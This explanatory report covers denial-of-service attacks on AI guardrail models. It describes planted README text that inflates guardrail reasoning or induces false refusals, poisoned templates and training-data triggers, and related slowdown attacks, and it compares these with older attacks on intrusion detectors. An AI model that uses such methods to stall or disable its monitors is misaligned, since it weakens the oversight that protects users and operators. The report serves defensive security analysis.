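# Denial-of-service attacks on the guardrail models that protect AI systems

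## What is a guardrail model, and what waits for its answer?

A guardrail model is a language model that checks another AI system's inputs, outputs or proposed actions and decides whether to allow or block them. Because the system waits for that decision, an attacker can do damage without getting anything forbidden past the check. The attacker can plant text in a web page or file that slows the guardrail until the work waiting on it stalls, or that makes it reject harmless requests. Both are denial-of-service attacks, which stop legitimate users from getting a service or make it too slow or too costly to use.

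### Tokens, and why long answers cost more

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. It can take in a long input more or less all at once, because the hardware processes the tokens side by side. But it produces output one token at a time, adding each token to the text so far and running again to produce the next, so an answer of 3,000 tokens takes a thousand times as many steps as an answer of three. A longer answer therefore keeps the user waiting longer, and it costs more on hosted models, whose providers generally charge by the token.

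*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) gives a formula for this. Let C be the computation for one run of the model over its input, and n the number of reasoning tokens it writes before the verdict. A guardrail that gives its verdict immediately uses C. One of the same size that reasons first uses at least (n + 1) × C, one run for each reasoning token and one for the verdict. A hundred tokens of reasoning, which is only a short paragraph, therefore multiply the computation about a hundredfold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) adds that models store and reuse earlier results, so each later run takes less computation than a full one and the difference in running time is smaller than the formula suggests. The value of n is not fixed in advance, because the guardrail writes until it finishes its analysis or reaches a limit set by the operator.

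### One check, step by step

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, so unlike a chatbot that only writes text, it can also click, run commands, edit files and send messages. It works in a loop, where it reads something, proposes an action, carries it out, and reads the result before proposing the next action. Much of what it reads, such as web pages, emails, files in public code repositories and messages from other agents, comes from outsiders, and nobody on the user's side has vouched for it.

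The guardrail sits between the proposal and the action. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, write one check in a compact notation. At step t the agent has a history, τₜ, made up of the user's task, everything the agent has observed, its memory and the actions it has already taken. It proposes an action, aₜ. The pair cₜ = (τₜ, aₜ) is the context, and the guardrail G receives it inside a prompt template 𝒯, a fixed set of instructions that lays out the safety policy and the form of the answer:

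rₜ = G(𝒯(cₜ)) = (φₜ, vₜ)

Here rₜ is the whole response, φₜ is the written analysis and vₜ is the verdict, allow or block.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. The agent opens the project's README file and the test, and both enter its history. It then proposes a command to install a missing package. The software around the agent holds the command back and sends it to the guardrail along with the history. The guardrail writes an analysis, which might cover what the command does, whether the developer asked for anything like it and whether the package comes from a trustworthy place, and ends with a verdict. The agent cannot safely continue until the verdict arrives. The software extracts the verdict from the response, and if it is "allow", the command runs and its output joins the history. If it is "block", the agent has to stop or find another way.

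The whole procedure repeats at the next action, with a longer history that still includes the README. Anything an outsider wrote in that file can therefore reach the guardrail at every later check in the session, unless the builder strips such material out beforehand, as some do.

In normal use the wait is tolerable. Zhou and colleagues timed WebGuard, a guardrail for agents that use a browser, at 1.28 seconds per step. ShieldAgent, which runs three separate checks on every action of a desktop agent, took 12.4 seconds. They also found that checks on the coding agent OpenHands took about 9.2 seconds per action. A typical repair task takes 15 to 30 actions, so checking adds more than two minutes to even a 15-action task.

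### Rules, classifiers and reasoning guardrails

Hand-written rules are the oldest kind of guardrail. They look at fixed features of an action, such as a keyword, the name of a tool or the folder a command would touch, and return pass or fail. They cost next to nothing. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, a comparison of safeguards for robot-like agents, found that *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026)

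AgentSpec, the only purely rule-based system in the test, made the agent only slightly slower than it was with no guardrail, while RoboSafe, the slowest system, made it take about twenty times as long. But rules don't account for context. Deleting a folder may be exactly what the user asked for or a disaster, and the command looks the same in both cases.

A classifier guardrail is a trained model that returns a label or a score with little or no written reasoning. The best-known family is Meta's Llama Guard, which sorts a user's request or a model's reply against a fixed list of harms. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) measured the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 alongside an agent whose own steps took 3.75 seconds each. The guardrail added 0.15 seconds and wrote three tokens on average. However, Llama Guard was designed to moderate content, and according to *AgentTrust*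 (2026), this causes trouble when it judges actions. Its verdict on a command that erases a disk depends on the surrounding text rather than on whether the command can be undone.

A reasoning guardrail reads the full context and writes out an analysis before its verdict. One such guardrail, built by Chen and colleagues, took 1.57 seconds and 78 tokens per check, about ten times as long as Llama Guard on the same hardware. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports nearly the same ratio on 500 test prompts, 0.664 seconds with reasoning and 0.067 without. Some guardrails are themselves agents with their own checklists. One of these, AGrail, took about eight times as long per check as a single guardrail model in the *ToolSafe* (2026) tests.

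The division of guardrails into kinds is a matter of convention. *SoK*, a 2025 survey of guardrails by Wang, Ji and colleagues, groups Llama Guard with the guardrails based on large language models, since Meta built it on one. Zhou and colleagues call it a classifier because of what it returns. The second grouping is more useful for studying delay, which depends mostly on how much text the guardrail generates.

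Agent builders moved towards reasoning guardrails because the danger in an agent's action often depends on its context, such as which web page the agent has just read and what the user asked for. There is some evidence that reasoning helps. Wang and colleagues attacked a small open model with nine kinds of jailbreak, inputs that get a model to produce what its safety rules forbid. The attacks succeeded 23.7% of the time with no guardrail and 13.5% with GuardReasoner, a reasoning guardrail, screening the requests. That was the lowest rate of the 13 set-ups they compared, but it came with some of the longest delays. A written analysis also helps human reviewers, who would have to read the whole history if the guardrail answered only "unsafe".

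The evidence that reasoning helps guardrail models is mixed. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na trained the same model twice on the same data, once to reason before giving a label and once to give only the label. On a 100-point scale that penalises both misses and false alarms, the model scored 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. The tests covered the moderation of requests and replies, where the harm is usually obvious from the text, and Na acknowledges that the benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help. They did not test whether reasoning helps a guardrail check the actions of agents, which is where builders have been adding it.

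### A separate check and a trained-in refusal

Developers also train the main model to refuse harmful requests. This safety training shapes the model's behavior in general, while a guardrail checks each action in context when the agent proposes it. A guardrail doesn't change the main model's parameters, so operators can add one to a model they did not build. If a system has both, a jailbreak has to get past both.

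*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains why OpenAI separates the reviewer from the main agent in its coding agent, Codex. The main agent is trained to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle. A separate reviewer only decides whether to approve actions, and its developers can test and improve that decision separately.

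The separation also matters for denial of service. A trained-in refusal is the main model's own answer, so there is no second model to wait for. To exploit it, an attacker has to make the main model refuse. A separate guardrail adds a second model to the path, with its own delays and mistakes.

OpenHands has the agent's own model rate the risk of each tool call as low, medium or high while it writes the call. Zhou and colleagues say Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works the same way, but Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation describes a separate classifier model that reviews actions before they run.

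### Two kinds of wrong verdict

A false positive is harmless content that the guardrail blocks. A false negative is harmful content that it allows. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for both. The company ran its guardrail on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of the first group and missed 17% of the second. In whole numbers:

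| | Guardrail allows | Guardrail blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls | 9,960 correct | 40 false positives |
| 52 dangerous actions | about 9 false negatives | about 43 correct |

The two rows come from separate collections, so the table does not give the share of dangerous actions in daily use, and the 17% is a rough figure because it is based on only 52 cases. Even a small false-positive rate matters because harmless actions vastly outnumber dangerous ones, and an agent's task is a long chain of them. If a task sends 30 actions to the guardrail and each has an independent 0.4% chance of a wrongful block, the chance of at least one is about 11%. At 8.5%, the rate Anthropic measured before it added a reasoning stage, the chance would be 93%. The reasoning stage also let more of the dangerous actions through.

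False positives tend to occur when harmless work resembles dangerous work. *StepGuard* (2026), which presents a guardrail that checks each tool call, analyzes 307 false positives. Harmless uses of sensitive tools made up 43.6% of them, and cases where the agent safely handled something suspicious made up another 25.7%. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* found a similar effect with robots. Llama Guard raised false alarms on 18.39% of safe tasks when it read the robot's detailed plan, compared with 2.68% at the earlier perception stage, plausibly because verbs in a step-by-step plan look riskier out of context. These errors occur without an attacker, and they show what an attacker would have to imitate to cause more of them.

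### Availability

Security engineers usually name three goals for a system. Confidentiality means secrets stay secret, integrity means nobody changes data or behaviour without permission, and availability means the system works when its legitimate users need it. People install guardrails mainly for the first two, to stop an agent from leaking a password or deleting a database.

Zhou and colleagues require a guardrail to block harmful actions and allow harmless ones, and to return its verdict within a predictable budget of time and computation. A guardrail that correctly blocks an action after twenty minutes of analysis meets the first requirement but fails the second, and the user has lost twenty minutes. A false positive also reduces availability, because it stops harmless work even when the guardrail responds promptly.

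Most studies of guardrails have tested only whether the verdict is right. Wang and colleagues also measured delay, but only on ordinary requests and on jailbreaks, which are meant to get past the guardrail rather than slow it down.

### Guardrails in everyday use

By late 2026 this kind of check is a routine part of commercial software. OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April. Codex does most of its work inside a sandbox, a closed-off area that limits which files and networks it can reach, and OpenAI doesn't review routine actions there. When an action would cross the sandbox's boundary, a second agent built on a reasoning model decides whether to allow it. Trębacz and colleagues describe a typical case in which 720 of 10,000 actions go to review and the reviewer denies seven.

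Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode, which sends tool calls to a classifier instead of asking the user to approve them. Anthropic argued that people had stopped reading the questions, 97% of which they approved. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one routine prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 13.6% refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

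Auto mode has since become the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. Existing rules decide some actions immediately, and reading files or editing them inside the project mostly skips the classifier. Shell commands and network requests generally go through it, and Anthropic says each check adds a round trip before the action can run.

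## How does this threat differ from prompt injection, jailbreaking and older attacks on security tools?

In the earlier example, a developer asked a coding agent to repair a failing test, and the agent read the project's README file first. Suppose the project is open source and an outsider added a few paragraphs to that README by proposing a documentation change, which a busy maintainer accepted. The outsider has no direct access to the developer's computer, the agent or the guardrail. The kind of attack depends on what the outsider wants those paragraphs to achieve.

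### One README, four attacks

If the attacker wants the agent to misbehave, the paragraphs contain an instruction, perhaps to copy the project's access keys to an outside server, that the attacker hopes the agent will treat as part of the job. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker leaves the instruction in material the agent fetches instead of typing it to the agent. The attack succeeds if the agent proposes the upload and the guardrail makes a false negative error by allowing it.

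In a jailbreak, the attacker is usually the user, and the goal is forbidden output. Someone who wants working malware from a coding agent might put a disguised request in their own repository's README and ask the agent to build what the file describes. If a guardrail screens the request or the result, the jailbreak succeeds only if the guardrail allows something it should block.

A denial-of-service attack can succeed without the guardrail missing anything. In a reasoning-extension attack, the added paragraphs lead the guardrail to write a far longer analysis than the case needs. The agent proposes installing a missing package, which is harmless, and the guardrail correctly allows it, but only after a quarter of an hour. In a refusal-inducing attack, the paragraphs lead the guardrail to block the installation. The agent behaves properly in both cases, but the developer still has a failing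 test.

| | Attacker's goal | Access needed | Error exploited | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Make the agent act against its user | Text in a file the agent will read | False negative | The harmful action runs |
| Jailbreak | Get output that the safety rules forbid | Usually an ordinary user's access | False negative | The model produces the forbidden output |
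| Reasoning-extension attack | Delay the agent or run up its costs | Text in a file the agent will read, and a surrogate model to prepare it on | None; the verdict can be correct | The verdict comes too late or costs too much |
| Refusal-inducing attack | Stop harmless work | Ranges from text in a file to control of the guardrail's training data | False positive | The guardrail blocks the harmless action |

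### What the attacker needs

Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker who can publish a web page, commit a file to a public repository or send a message that enters an agent's workflow. The attacker also has enough computing power to run a surrogate model, a stand-in guardrail used to prepare the text. The attacker doesn't know the target guardrail's parameters, its prompt template or the user's task, and has to wait for an agent to read the text in the course of ordinary work. Afterwards, the attacker sees only outward signs, such as slow responses, timeouts or an action that never completes.

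Indirect prompt injection uses the same channel but has a different goal. A payload aimed at the guardrail even fits a broad definition of prompt injection, since someone wrote it into a model's input to change what the model does. But the label can mislead defenders, because many defences against injection look for orders addressed to the agent or train the agent to ignore them. When the guardrail is separate, the attack still works even if the agent ignores the planted text completely, because the text only has to be in the history when the guardrail reads it.

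Zhou and colleagues define success as a ratio. Let φₜ be the analysis that the guardrail writes for a harmless context, and φₜ(p) the analysis it writes when the same context also contains the payload p. With vertical bars for length, the attack succeeds when

|φₜ(p)| / |φₜ| ≥ ρ

where ρ is a threshold. The verdict does not appear in the formula, so it makes no difference whether the guardrail finally allows the action or blocks it. They also count an attack as successful when a check exceeds a budget of time or length that the operator has set. That is probably the more useful test, because a check that grows from one second to twenty could go unnoticed in an overnight job and still be very annoying in a live session.

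Refusal-inducing attacks have a different research history, and the attackers studied often start with more access. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, consider a server that screens every request before answering it. The user's own software inserts whatever the user types into a stored template, and the attacker adds a short string to that template. The attacker might do this by exploiting a software flaw that lets them write files, or by posing as a supplier of useful templates. Some of these attackers can read the safeguard's parameters, which is realistic when the developer has published them, and others can only send queries and see the replies. Zhang and colleagues also consider attackers who corrupt the model by adding bad examples to its training data. In one version, the examples plant a hidden trigger that makes the model refuse only requests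 containing a certain phrase.

The formal goal is strict. Write f(m) = 1 when the safeguard judges a request m unsafe and f(m) = 0 when it judges it safe. A request joins the user's text, mᵤ, to the template, mₜ, and the attacker changes the template to g(mₜ). For every safe mᵤ, the attacker wants

f(mᵤ ⊕ mₜ) = 0 and f(mᵤ ⊕ g(mₜ)) = 1

where ⊕ means joining two texts. The word "every" matters because the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, so one addition has to spoil any request.

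Someone who can write files on the user's computer could do a lot of other damage, but Zhang and colleagues argue that adding a few words to a template is stealthier than, for example, shutting the program down. Planting text in a README has a similar effect and requires much less access, because the agent's history carries the text into every later check, just as an altered template would. When Zhou and colleagues planted text in README and configuration files for the coding agent OpenHands, it caused the delay they wanted and also some false alarms.

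### Where the standard lists put these attacks

Security teams often plan from published lists of risks, and denial of service against a guardrail fits these lists only partly. OWASP (2026), a non-profit that ranks software security risks, issued a new Top 10 for language-model applications in August. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection is still first and "unbounded consumption" is sixth. A reasoning-extension attack belongs in the sixth category, which in the 2025 edition, as SC Media described it, included heavy use of pay-per-query services that leaves the provider with unsustainable costs.

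MITRE's catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, ATLAS, has closer matches. *Denial of AI Service* covers both floods of requests and inputs crafted to need "heavy amounts of useless compute". *Cost Harvesting* covers attempts to raise the victim's bill. One variant, *Agentic Resource Consumption*, involves adding hostile prompts to a model's context, which is close to what the README does. Another, *Resource-Intensive Queries*, relies on a small number of inputs that each need a lot of compute, and MITRE notes that these may be harder to detect than a flood.

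None of these three ATLAS entries mentions guardrails or false positives. A refusal-inducing attack aims to deny service but needs no extra computation, so the entries on wasted resources describe it poorly. A team working down the lists could check its main model for runaway costs but not its guardrail, and could easily miss that outsiders might make the guardrail refuse harmless requests.

### The general argument

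Both attacks rest on an argument that does not depend on the details of any one guardrail:

1. The guardrail reads text that outsiders can write.
2. The time it takes, or the verdict it gives, depends on that text.
3. Other work waits for the verdict.
4. Therefore an outsider who chooses the text well can delay or stop other work.

Builders can try to make any of the premises false. Stripping outsiders' text from the guardrail's input removes premise 1. Letting actions run and reviewing them afterwards removes premise 3, but then the guardrail can no longer prevent any of them.

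Premise 2 covers both a guardrail's running time and its verdict, and the two are not equally easy to change. To notice that an upload command came from the README and not from the developer, a guardrail has to let the README affect its verdict. Its running time doesn't have to depend on the README in the same way. A classifier guardrail that always writes three tokens takes roughly the same time whatever the file contains, except that longer files take longer to read. An attacker may still be able to make it refuse, but will have much more trouble making it slow.

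The argument shows only that outsiders have some influence. A README that adds half a second to each check satisfies all three premises, but the delay is too small to matter. How much influence an attacker can get, and how hard it is to find text that works, have to be measured. In the OpenHands tests, Zhou and colleagues estimate that a planted README raised the checking time for a typical task from about 138 seconds to over 59 minutes.

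### Couldn't the attacker just disrupt the agent?

One objection is that someone who can edit the README has easier ways to waste the developer's time. They could mislead the agent with false build instructions, or plant an ordinary injection that orders it to stop. On this view, the guardrail gives the attacker no additional power, the problem is that agents read unvetted files, and the remedy is to vet those files.

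For a single developer with a private guardrail, this is mostly right. The developer can see that the agent has stalled and stop it, and the damage is similar to what false instructions would cause. Zhou and colleagues rightly stress that a poisoned file stays in the repository and affects later sessions, including other developers' sessions, but false build instructions would stay there too.

The objection is weaker when many agents share a guardrail. False build instructions affect only the agents that read them, but a text that stalls a shared guardrail also delays agents that never opened the repository, because their checks wait in the same queue. Zhou and colleagues tested this with four worker agents whose actions went through one guardrail in turn, and a single poisoned worker kept the others waiting for 113 to 146 seconds. The test system was small, and a stall delays other agents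 most when the guardrail handles checks one at a time. A large provider that spreads checks over many machines would lose a smaller share of its capacity to one text, so an attacker would need many agents to read it at about the same time.

The defences that apply also differ. A well-trained agent may ignore a README that orders it to stop, but the guardrail's job is to examine that README closely at every check. If the checks become slow enough, whoever runs the system will be tempted to switch them off, a temptation that false build instructions don't create.

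### Older attacks on security tools

None of the numbered premises is specific to language models, so older security tools that meet them should have the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless write that the vulnerability "has no analogue in prior safety architectures". They may be thinking of the rules and classifiers that guarded earlier AI systems. Their review of related work covers attacks on language models but not network security, where researchers have been stalling protective software with carefully chosen input for more than twenty years.

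*Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (Crosby and Wallach, 2003) studies programs that run quickly on ordinary input and very slowly on rare, worst-case input. Its main example is the hash table, a common way of storing items so that a program can find them quickly. The program computes a number from each item and uses it to choose one of many buckets. When the items spread evenly, each bucket holds only a few and the program can search it almost instantly. When all the items land in one bucket, the program has to search every stored item each time it adds another, so storing n items takes work proportional to n² instead of n.

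This practically never happens by chance. An attacker can cause it if they know the hash function, the function always gives the same result for the same item, and they can supply or predict the items and get enough of them to the victim. These conditions resemble the first two premises, but also require the attacker to know exactly how the program works.

Crosby and Wallach tried the attack on Bro, an intrusion detection system, which is software that watches network traffic for signs of an attack. Bro used a hash table to spot outsiders probing for open ports. A laptop sent it packets that would all land in the same bucket of that table, at 16 kilobits per second, less than a dial-up modem could carry. On their hardware, Bro normally handled about 1,200 packets a second, but it managed only 24 a second on the attack packets. It dropped as much as 71% of its traffic.

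Bro only observed traffic and the network did not wait for it, so packets that Bro dropped still reached their destination unexamined. The attack therefore made Bro miss traffic, much like a guardrail that fails open and lets actions through when no verdict arrives. Crosby and Wallach pointed out that stalling Bro would be an excellent first step for an intruder who wanted to hide another attack.

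Three years later, Smith, Estan and Jha carried out such a two-part attack on Snort, another popular intrusion detector (*Backtracking Algorithmic Complexity Attacks Against a NIDS*, 2006). Snort compares each packet with thousands of rules, each a list of conditions, such as one string followed later by another. If a later condition fails, Snort goes back to the next place where an earlier condition matched and tries again. A packet that satisfies the early conditions many times but never the last one forces Snort to try all the combinations. If a rule has k such conditions and the packet is n bytes long, the work can grow in proportion to nᵏ. With k = 4, doubling the length multiplies the work by 16, and in one test they measured an increase almost that large. The worst packets took 1.5 million times as long to process as average traffic, and about 8% of the more than 3,800 rules were vulnerable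 to some degree.

They then made 300 attempts to break into a test machine with an exploit from the Nimda worm, which Snort recognises. With no other attack under way, Snort reported all 300. When they also sent one slow-to-process packet every three seconds, Snort reported none of the break-in attempts. The only signs of trouble were high processor use and an occasional port-scan warning about the slow packets.

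Smith and colleagues focused mainly on slipping attacks past a detector. They also noted that an intrusion prevention system, which inspects packets before passing them on, would lose legitimate traffic if it fell behind. A guardrail that holds back an agent's actions until it has checked them is in the same position.

Denial of service through false positives also has a precedent in older security tools. Some systems wrote their own filters by extracting patterns from traffic that looked like a new worm and blocking whatever matched them. In *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, Chung and Mok (2006) showed that an attacker could manipulate such a system into blocking legitimate traffic, causing a denial of service on the network it protected. An obvious defense is to test each new filter against a collection of normal traffic before using it. Chung and Mok (2007) argued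 that this fails when normal traffic has certain common characteristics, and they devised two attacks that get around it.

An allergy attack changes the filter, which then blocks matching traffic from anyone. In this respect it is more like the poisoned training data that Zhang and colleagues describe than the README, which affects a verdict only when it is in the guardrail's input. But the attacker's aim and the kind of error are the same as in a refusal-inducing attack.

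The best-known case of a security check stopping the service it protected was an accident at Cloudflare, whose network filters traffic for a large number of websites. In *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, Graham-Cumming (2019) explains that an engineer released a firewall rule meant to detect attempts to smuggle code into web pages. The rule contained a badly written regular expression (a compact description of a text pattern), which made the matching software backtrack much as Snort had. Processors reached full load across Cloudflare's network, its traffic fell by about 80%, and visitors to its customers' sites saw error pages during the 27-minute outage.

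The rule was running in a test mode that blocked nothing, so it could not have caused a false positive. It still took the service down, because Cloudflare's servers had to run it on live requests. Cloudflare had tested the rule beforehand on a large set of requests that the firewall should block or let through. The rule passed, but the tests did not measure processor time. Most studies of guardrails also leave out processing time.

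Cloudflare recovered by disabling the firewall component worldwide at 14:07. Traffic was back to normal two minutes later, but the firewall stayed off until 14:52, so customers went about 45 minutes without it while other defences kept running. No attacker was involved, although staff at first suspected one. An attacker who caused the same overload on purpose could have used that time to send requests the firewall would normally block.

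Given these cases, Zhou and colleagues' claim is too broad. Bro and Snort could be slowed by input that took a lot of computation to process, allergy attacks deliberately exploited false positives, and traffic through Cloudflare's firewall stalled when a check couldn't keep up. The conflict between thorough checking and predictable computing time is also familiar. *Robust and Fast Pattern Matching for Intrusion Detection* (2010), from Bell Labs, explains that a detector's rule language should be expressive enough to describe attacks precisely and simple enough to match with a small, predictable amount of computation, and that these requirements often conflict. In its tests, one rule slowed a detector to nearly one packet per second.

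### What language models add

The text that triggers the problem can now be ordinary prose. Crosby and Wallach had to compute packets that collided in a particular hash table, and Smith and colleagues filled theirs with repeated fragments. Neither kind of packet would make sense to a person reading it. Zhou and colleagues disguised the text in their README as a security policy, which is normal in a README, and a maintainer reviewing the change might see nothing wrong. But some attacks on guardrails still use text that looks odd. Zhang and colleagues also produced near-gibberish strings of about 30 characters, which avoid notice mostly because they are short.

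A guardrail model's computation is also harder to limit. In the older cases, engineers could repair the tool without making it worse at its job. Crosby and Wallach recommended universal hashing, in which the program picks its hash function at random from a large family when it starts. The chance that any two items collide is provably small, so an attacker who doesn't know which function was picked can't prepare collisions in advance. Smith and colleagues had Snort remember which conditions it had already tried at which positions, so that it never repeated a search that had failed. This capped the work on a rule at an amount proportional to n², kept the worst slowdown under a factor of ten, and left the meaning of every rule unchanged. Snort then caught all 300 Nimda attempts. Cloudflare decided to switch to pattern-matching software with guaranteed limits on running time.

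Reasoning guardrails have no equivalent repair so far. Engineers can't predict from the input how long the analysis will be, and they have no proof that a shorter analysis would reach the same verdict. Operators can strictly limit the analysis by capping the number of tokens, but a guardrail that hits the cap may not have reached its verdict, whereas the repaired Snort finished its search. Na found that a moderation model did equally well without written reasoning, which suggests that some guardrails could skip the analysis with little loss of accuracy. But that result is an average over a set of tests and doesn't guarantee accuracy in a particular case.

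Attacks on guardrails cause smaller relative slowdowns than the older attacks on security tools. Zhou and colleagues report token amplification of 13 to 63 times in their main tests, compared with a 1.5-million-fold slowdown for Snort. But a guardrail check is slow to begin with. An attack packet kept Snort busy for seconds, while the longest guardrail call Zhou and colleagues recorded took more than twelve minutes.

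The attack can also carry over from one vendor's model to another's. Crosby and Wallach computed about 90,000 strings that collided in version 5.6.1 of the programming language Perl, and loading them took 6,506 seconds. The same strings took under two seconds in version 5.8.0, because its developers had changed the hash function. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues prepared text on one openly available guardrail model and tested it on seven others, including models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and it made every model's analysis at least thirteen times as long. Keeping the guardrail's instructions secret, the closest equivalent to the secret choice of hash function in universal hashing, didn't offer much protection. Text prepared for one prompt template still worked with two others.

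The attack transferred unevenly between models, though. A payload for web agents prepared on one model slowed that model by a factor of about 3, DeepSeek-R1 by about 7 and GPT-4o mini by nearly 28. Two of the three closed models in the main tests, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, date from 2024, so the results are weaker evidence about the models that commercial guardrails use now.

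## How can a text make a guardrail reason for too long?

At each step of writing an answer, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including one that ends the answer. If the chance of picking that token were q at every step, the expected length would be 1/q tokens. Lowering q from 1 in 300 to 1 in 10,000 would lengthen the average answer from 300 tokens to 10,000. *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that a ceiling on the chance of stopping guarantees a minimum expected length.

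In practice, the chance that a guardrail stops generating varies from step to step. It is close to zero in the middle of a sentence and high once the guardrail has written its verdict. An attacker who wants to slow the guardrail down therefore needs text that keeps it from finishing its analysis.

### Earlier slowdown attacks on language models

Attacks of this kind existed before chatbots. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes NMTSloth, an attack on translation software in which changing a single character or token of the input raised processing time by 85% to 3,153%. The change delayed the end marker, and the usual settings allowed a long delay: 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models permitted outputs of 500 to 600 tokens, far longer than a typical translation. A later attack, Engorgio, used prompts that keep the end marker unlikely, which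 made the outputs of large language models roughly 2 to 13 times as long.

Attackers can also make a model that reasons before it answers produce a long analysis by giving it a hard problem. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) planted puzzles in pages that a chatbot consults to answer a question. The model worked on the puzzle in its hidden reasoning and then answered the user's question correctly, so the user saw nothing wrong except perhaps a longer wait. The reasoning grew 13-fold on one set of factual questions and 46-fold on another. The problems that people find hardest did not always produce the longest reasoning. Three reasoning models spent more than twice as many tokens on an ordinary logic puzzle as on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

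Other attackers send the slow request themselves. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write short, natural-sounding prompts, which reasoning models answered with 19,263 reasoning tokens on average. The responses were 6 to 7 times as long as those to ordinary queries. In a simulated shared service that limited each response to 32,000 tokens, attackers who sent 10% of the requests used 64.3% of the computing time and roughly halved the throughput left for everyone else. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports cutting a service's throughput to as little as 1% of its capacity with fewer than ten requests a minute. *NaturalSloth* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) got excessive output from a wide range of models with plain instructions to carry out impractical and pointless tasks.

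### What amplification measures

Results like these usually come as a ratio, and the ratio means little without knowing what it compares. Gu and colleagues define the amplification of an attack input x as

A(x) = M(x) / median of M(x₀) over all x₀ in B(x)

where M is the chosen measure of cost, such as tokens, seconds or energy, and B(x) is a set of harmless inputs that match x in the model, the settings, the hardware and the kind of task. If the attack input is an altered copy of a real one, they divide by the cost of the unaltered copy.

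In their main tests, Zhou and colleagues divide the length of the guardrail's written analysis of an attacked input by the length of its analysis of an equally long harmless input. They measure both lengths in characters, although they often call the result token amplification. Matching the input lengths matters because the attacker's text makes the input longer, and a guardrail may write more about a longer input.

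Ratios from different studies are hard to compare because their baselines differ. Liu and colleagues also report a factor of 286.7 for their prompts, but that figure compares the length of the response with the length of the attacker's own prompt. Compared with responses to ordinary queries, the factor is the 6 to 7 given above. A model that normally writes little can also show a large ratio after a moderate increase. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, the open model Qwen3.5-9B wrote 521,697 characters under attack and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 77,176, yet the amplification was 26.3 for Qwen and 63.4 for DeepSeek. This is because Qwen's analyses of harmless inputs already ran to about 20,000 characters, and DeepSeek's to about 1,200.

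The amplification ratio also depends on the operator's length limit, as Gu and colleagues point out. Suppose a guardrail normally writes 200 tokens and an attack makes it write until it reaches the limit. That attack has a ratio of 50 if the limit is 10,000 tokens but only 10 if it is 2,000.

### Unrelated work barely slows a guardrail

Zhou and colleagues tried six earlier methods on a guardrail built from Claude 3.5 Haiku and the prompt template of ToolSafe, a system for checking an agent's tool calls. For each method, they generated texts using its own procedure, planted them in the same agent context, and recorded the longest analysis that resulted. The methods were Engorgio, OverThink, ReasoningBomb, ThinkTrap, Crabs and RECUR. Crabs expands a question into a tree of further questions, and RECUR tries to trap a model in repeated rounds of reflection.

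| Text planted in the context | Length of analysis (characters) | Reported amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless text of matching length | 1,984 | 1.00 |
| Engorgio | 2,207 | 1.11 |
| ThinkTrap | 2,207 | 1.11 |
| Crabs | 2,270 | 1.14 |
| OverThink | 2,283 | 1.15 |
| RECUR | 2,298 | 1.16 |
| ReasoningBomb | 2,379 | 1.20 |
| Zhou and colleagues' own text | 61,981 | 27.7 |

The last ratio, 27.7, does not match the first row, since 61,981 divided by 1,984 is 31.2. It would match a baseline of about 2,240 characters, so it may come from a different comparison. The earlier methods had almost no effect, and Zhou and colleagues put that effect within the normal variation in a guardrail's output.

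Their explanation is that a guardrail has a narrow task. A chatbot reads a web page to use it, so a problem on the page can look like part of the work. A guardrail's instructions tell it to judge whether an action is safe given everything the agent has read, so it can note a puzzle on the page and move on without solving it.

The comparison covers only one model with one template, and that model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, has no built-in reasoning mode, whereas OverThink and ReasoningBomb were designed for models that do. Zhou and colleagues also had to partly reconstruct RECUR and ThinkTrap because no code was available. These methods had little effect on this guardrail, but someone might still adapt a puzzle so that solving it seemed necessary for judging the action.

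### More of the guardrail's own job

Zhou and colleagues' attack gives the guardrail more of the work it already does. Builders usually tell a reasoning guardrail to list kinds of risk, assess each one, weigh the evidence and then give a verdict, and some also train the model on analyses written this way. This fixed structure helps the guardrail avoid skipping a risk and lets software find the verdict at the end.

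The planted text resembles another part of that analysis. The guardrail receives the operator's instructions and the agent's history as one sequence of tokens, and it can't reliably tell which requirements came from the operator. It therefore tends to treat the extra structure as part of its task and complete it before giving a verdict. In one example, about 800 characters of planted text led to an analysis of more than 50,000 characters.

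A guardrail model can be compared to a building inspector with a two-page checklist. The inspector will probably ignore a crossword left in the folder, but may well fill in thirty extra pages of checklist if they are in the same typeface.

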